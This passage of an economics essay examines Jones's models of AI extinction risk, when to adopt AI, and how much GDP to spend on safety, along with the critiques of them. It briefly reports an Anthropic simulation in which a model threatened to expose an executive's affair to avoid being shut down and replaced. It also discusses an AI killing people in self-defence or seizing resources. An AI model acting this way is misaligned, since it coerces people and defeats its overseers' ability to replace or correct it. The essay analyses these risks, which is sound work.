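Jones anticipated part of the objection in the conclusion of his 2023 paper, written before Houlden's post and Lashkari's slides. He wrote that safety investments may lower the risk and that it may be best to delay AI until they have. He added that at some point it may be impossible to lower the risk any further, "and then calculations like those in this paper apply".

Jones's caveat is a fair defence of the model as a final test, but it makes the cutoffs much less useful before that point. A risk below the cutoff means that adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, not that now is the right time. For example, again with γ = 2 and 10% growth, a one-time risk of 4% is already under the 4.9% cutoff. But if safety work lowers that risk by 10% a year, the planner does best to wait about 11 years, until it has dropped to 1.3%. The net gain from AI is then more than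 twice as large as if the planner adopts it today. The risk is still falling when the planner adopts AI, so adoption comes earlier than Jones's caveat implies.

Jones's talks and interviews add little analysis of timing. Markus' Academy's summary of his 2023 lecture lists the debate about slowing AI only under the introduction. In a May 2024 article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, he said that "any investments in reducing that risk are really valuable". By October 2025 he had turned to spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Hoover Institution's summary of a talk he gave there, lists the question of whether society is "massively underinvesting" in reducing AI's dangers.

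His policy views go further than his models. In San Francisco, he favoured an agreement to slow AI development and proposed a chip tax that would both slow it and fund safety research. He had already argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that as people get richer, it may be best to slow economic growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives. But he has not yet worked out how these options would affect his cutoffs.

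### A real delay

Anthropic, which Jones joined in 2026, has since delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

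Houlden's six-month pause stops all use of advanced AI, so Anthropic's six-week delay is much smaller by comparison than their lengths suggest. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and a one-time risk of 4%, a three-day delay in AI's benefits is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by only about one in 100,000. Whether Anthropic's delay lowers the risk by that much depends on what the company achieves in those six weeks that it would not have achieved otherwise.

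The calculation leaves out what a company loses to its competitors by waiting, and that loss would matter more in a longer pause. In the baseline model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before a follower overtakes it.

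## Should a country spend 1% of GDP or more on reducing the risk?

In his later paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and considers only how much to spend on safety. Lashkari doubted that safety spending can be considered separately from AI development. Jones concluded in March 2025 that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even for people who care nothing about future generations. The economists who discussed the paper largely agreed that too little money goes to safety. The 1% figure is less well supported, because the model leaves out most of what the spending would cost.

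### The spending model

A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period comes a one-time risk of extinction, and safety spending lowers it. The person keeps spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and δ is the one-time risk. V is the value of the person's remaining life, in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. To get a rough minimum, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. He sets V at 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

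The full model replaces the guess for η with a formula. If a country spends a share s of its GDP every year for T years, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)].

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending could remove at most a share φ of it, and one year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that removable part. At baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would then lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, with γ at 2, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When Jones changes one input at a time, optimal spending ranges from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP.

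Because the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including a one-time risk from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Jones still showed the same figures in his August 2025 slides, and the abstract of his book chapter from that year repeats the 1% conclusion. Dave Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school in January 2026, also reported an average of just over 8% and zero in about a third of the runs.

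### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's rule is to spend nothing if ξ × T × W is below 1, where W is the most a person would pay, in years of income, to remove all of the removable risk. At baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending seems clearly worthwhile.

The formula includes a factor of 10 because ten years of spending reduces the risk more than one year does. But ten years of spending also costs ten times as much, and the model counts only one year of the cost to the person. If it counts all ten years, the 10 cancels out, the result is 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero.

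The baseline answer, 15.8% of GDP, also fails a simpler check. Spending that much for ten years would cost 1.58 years of income, but Jones's own figure for the most a person would pay is 0.6 years. The spending would also remove only two-thirds of the removable risk. It would cost about $27 million for each life it can be expected to save, while Jones values a life at $10 million.

The table compares Jones's equation with a version that counts all ten years of cost. The second column and the first-column figures for risks of 5% and 10% are new calculations from his inputs.

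| One-time risk without spending | Jones's equation | All ten years of cost counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 1%, with some weight on future people | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With the full cost included, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile only if the one-time risk is about 2.6% or more. In Jones's simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, the share of runs in which optimal spending is zero would rise from a third to more than four-fifths. If the risk could be as high as 10%, that share would be about half.

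The 1.8% estimate has the same problem. Spread over ten years, it becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. That is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety now, so the correction weakens the case for spending 1% of GDP much more than it weakens the case for increasing current spending.

### How good are the risk figures?

Jones assumed a 1% risk to be cautious. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Once all the costs are counted, his conclusion requires a risk closer to those estimates, so the quality of the estimates matters more than it first seemed.

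Lashkari had doubts about the survey and listed several biases that can distort such answers, including overconfidence and the framing of questions. He also quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. A harsher critic called the survey part of a well-funded panic campaign. If the researchers' lower median of 5% is twice the true risk, the true risk is 2.5%, just below the level at which spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile.

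Lashkari also asked what a planner should do if nobody can settle on a probability. One answer is to prepare for the worst plausible case. A planner who considers a 10% probability plausible would then spend 15.8% of GDP a year even with all the costs counted, but a planner who rejects such high estimates might spend nothing.

Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is also inconclusive. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones thinks the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests that similar spending could make sense. Lashkari replied that Covid caused identifiable deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would pay for. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would also cost about 40 times as much as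 the pandemic losses, to reduce a risk about three times as large.

Lashkari suggested another comparison, climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters. He put current US spending on prevention and mitigation at 0.6 to 1.2%, apparently of GDP, so 1% is within the range of what a rich country already spends to reduce a long-term threat. But he also put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's minimum would have roughly matched total AI investment at the time.

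### What would the money buy?

The least certain input is how much spending can lower the risk. For the United States, 1% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about $3.1 trillion, or $9,100 per person. At a value of $10 million per life, this spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. Under Jones's baseline formula, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points.

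Jones's formula may underestimate the effect of small budgets. It makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the hundredth, although researchers would presumably start with the most promising projects. In his San Francisco talk, Jones defended a smaller sum, $100 billion a year, which would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 points over a decade. He compared it with current spending of perhaps $1 billion and described the gap as a hundredfold under-investment.

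When asked what $100 billion could pay for, Jones answered, "Clearly, I don't know", according to the San Francisco Fed transcript. He suggested more computing power for safety research and a shift towards narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. The economist and minister Andrew Leigh listed more specific measures, aimed at engineered pandemics, in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. They include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, wastewater monitoring and faster vaccine production. These would help against one of the dangers Jones describes, a person who uses AI to design a lethal virus, but not against an AI that people cannot control.

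After a conference where Jones presented the paper, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that the only known way to reduce that second danger is to slow AI progress dramatically, and "that ain't happening". He thinks people won't slow AI because it is too valuable to them. If so, a superintelligent AI would have no reason to fear that people would destroy it, and so no reason to kill them in self-defence.

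Even if Gans is right about the value of AI, this argument has a gap, because people can value AI in general and still shut down a particular system to replace it with a better one. Leigh described a simulation by Anthropic in which an executive planned to shut down and replace a model that was doing useful work as the company's email agent. The model learned of the plan and threatened to reveal the executive's affair.

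Self-defence is also only one possible motive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, because it could want energy or computing power that people need for something else. The AI's usefulness to people wouldn't remove that conflict. Gans does think the misuse of AI by malicious people deserves more attention.

His claim about slowing AI doesn't rule out large spending, either. The 4% of GDP in Jones's Covid comparison was mostly lost output, not money for research. If slowing AI is what reduces the risk, the growth that people give up counts as spending on safety, and the same test applies to it.

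### Do Growiec and Prettner support Jones?

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, reach even larger numbers than Jones. They calculate that, with log utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth from AI, people would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With γ at 2, people would give up almost all of it.

This supports Jones's view that safety is worth a lot, but it doesn't show that a country should spend such sums. The 87.5% is the most people would pay for a guarantee that removes the whole risk, and no such guarantee is available. To set a safety budget, a country has to know how much risk each extra dollar removes, which Growiec and Prettner don't estimate.

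Their results for γ = 2 also depend on an implausibly high value of life. Working backwards from their tables, today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which their formula makes life worth nothing. With γ at 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. That explains why their planner rejects AI if the one-time risk is above about one in 100,000, while Jones's γ = 2 planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. Their log-utility case is more reasonable because it values a year of life at about 11 years of consumption.

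In their later paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that people who think humanity might soon die out have less reason to invest in the future, so a greater danger can make them less willing to pay for prevention. The one exception they allow is that people may still support a measure they believe will lower the risk. Jones's model falls under this exception because its spending lowers the risk. The paper therefore helps explain why societies spend so little, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

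### What asteroid defence shows

Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) looked at what governments have actually paid to prevent extinction in *Existential AI risk*, her discussion of Jones's paper. She called the paper's core conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, seemingly "incontrovertible", but doubted whether any government would spend on the scale that Jones's figures imply.

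Asteroids are a useful comparison because a large one could kill everyone, and a country that deflects it protects the whole world. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in a test called DART. Chevalier generously puts the cost of US asteroid defence at $3 billion and estimates that this defence halved the danger. Over ten years, that lowers the risk to the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,080 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values each life at $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old would have 30 years left to live when the risk arrives ten years from now.

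Chevalier's number is rough because part of her risk estimate comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, which she counts as if they would kill every American. Without them, the implied value of a life rises to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure.

Neither number shows that Jones values life too highly. Chevalier measures what governments have spent, and a government can spend too little. She offers two possible explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, which would count against Jones's method. Or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, in which case the low spending is a mistake and weak evidence of what they value. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not take on asteroid defence, so indifference seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

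She also sees a free-rider problem between countries, because a nation that pays for AI safety also protects those that don't. The incentive to pay is weakest for small countries. One with a tenth of America's population and GDP would have a tenth of the money, but would have to reduce the risk by as much as America would to justify spending 1% of its GDP for its own citizens' sake. Leigh made the same point about free riding in his lecture, and added that future generations, who have the most at stake, cannot vote or pay.

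Rivalry could be worse than free riding. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricts its own AI development, other countries may speed up theirs and undo some of the benefit. Poorer countries have the strongest reason to do this because they have the most to gain from fast growth. Countries have no similar incentive to undermine asteroid defence, because they gain nothing from leaving an asteroid on course. Europe is helping with Hera, a mission that will study the results of DART.

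### From the paper to the public

Jones's figures reached a wider audience in late 2025, often without their uncertainty. A *New York Times* column of 15 November, *An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?*, put 1% of US GDP at about $300 billion. It compared this with an estimate that the world had spent just over $100 million on reducing AI's existential risk the year before, or 0.03% as much. The column, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing*, also reported that spending 1% was justified in almost every scenario. That fits Jones's results when he changed one input at a time, but only 65% of his simulations reached 1%.

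A month earlier, Impatient_Longtermist (2025), a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, had used the same $100 million estimate to argue that safety funding was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), gave Jones's range as 1 to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The upper dollar figure is wrong, since 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. The size of the shortfall also depends on what counts as safety spending. The $1 billion that Jones mentioned in San Francisco includes work inside AI companies, and 1% of GDP is about 300 times that amount.

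One commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people, can save a life for about $5,000. To match that, spending $100 billion a year for a decade would have to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, even counting all eight billion people alive. That is more than the whole risk in Jones's baseline. The objection is much weaker against small budgets, since an extra $100 million would need to lower the risk by only 0.00025 percentage points. The post's author replied that Jones was writing for governments, which value their own citizens' lives at around $10 million each and don't usually compare spending on road safety with charity abroad.

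### What Jones has said since

Jones has become less specific about how much to spend, though more specific about policy. In January 2026 he told Gilson that he couldn't say "exactly what the right number is", but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He added that even a 1% risk would justify economically large measures.

He compares the companies' race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company can tell itself that slowing down alone won't stop the others, and that it is safer than they are. When people object that China would race ahead, he answers that a contest between two countries is easier to manage than one between many companies. China doesn't want everyone to die either, so the two countries could negotiate an agreement and let outside inspectors check compliance, as countries have done with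 nuclear weapons.

The March 2025 paper ended with the question of whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. In San Francisco, Jones later proposed a tax of perhaps ten times the chips' price, which could raise a lot of money even if it slowed AI sharply. The revenue would equal what buyers spent on chips before the tax if purchases fell by 90%, and a tenth of that if they fell by 99%.
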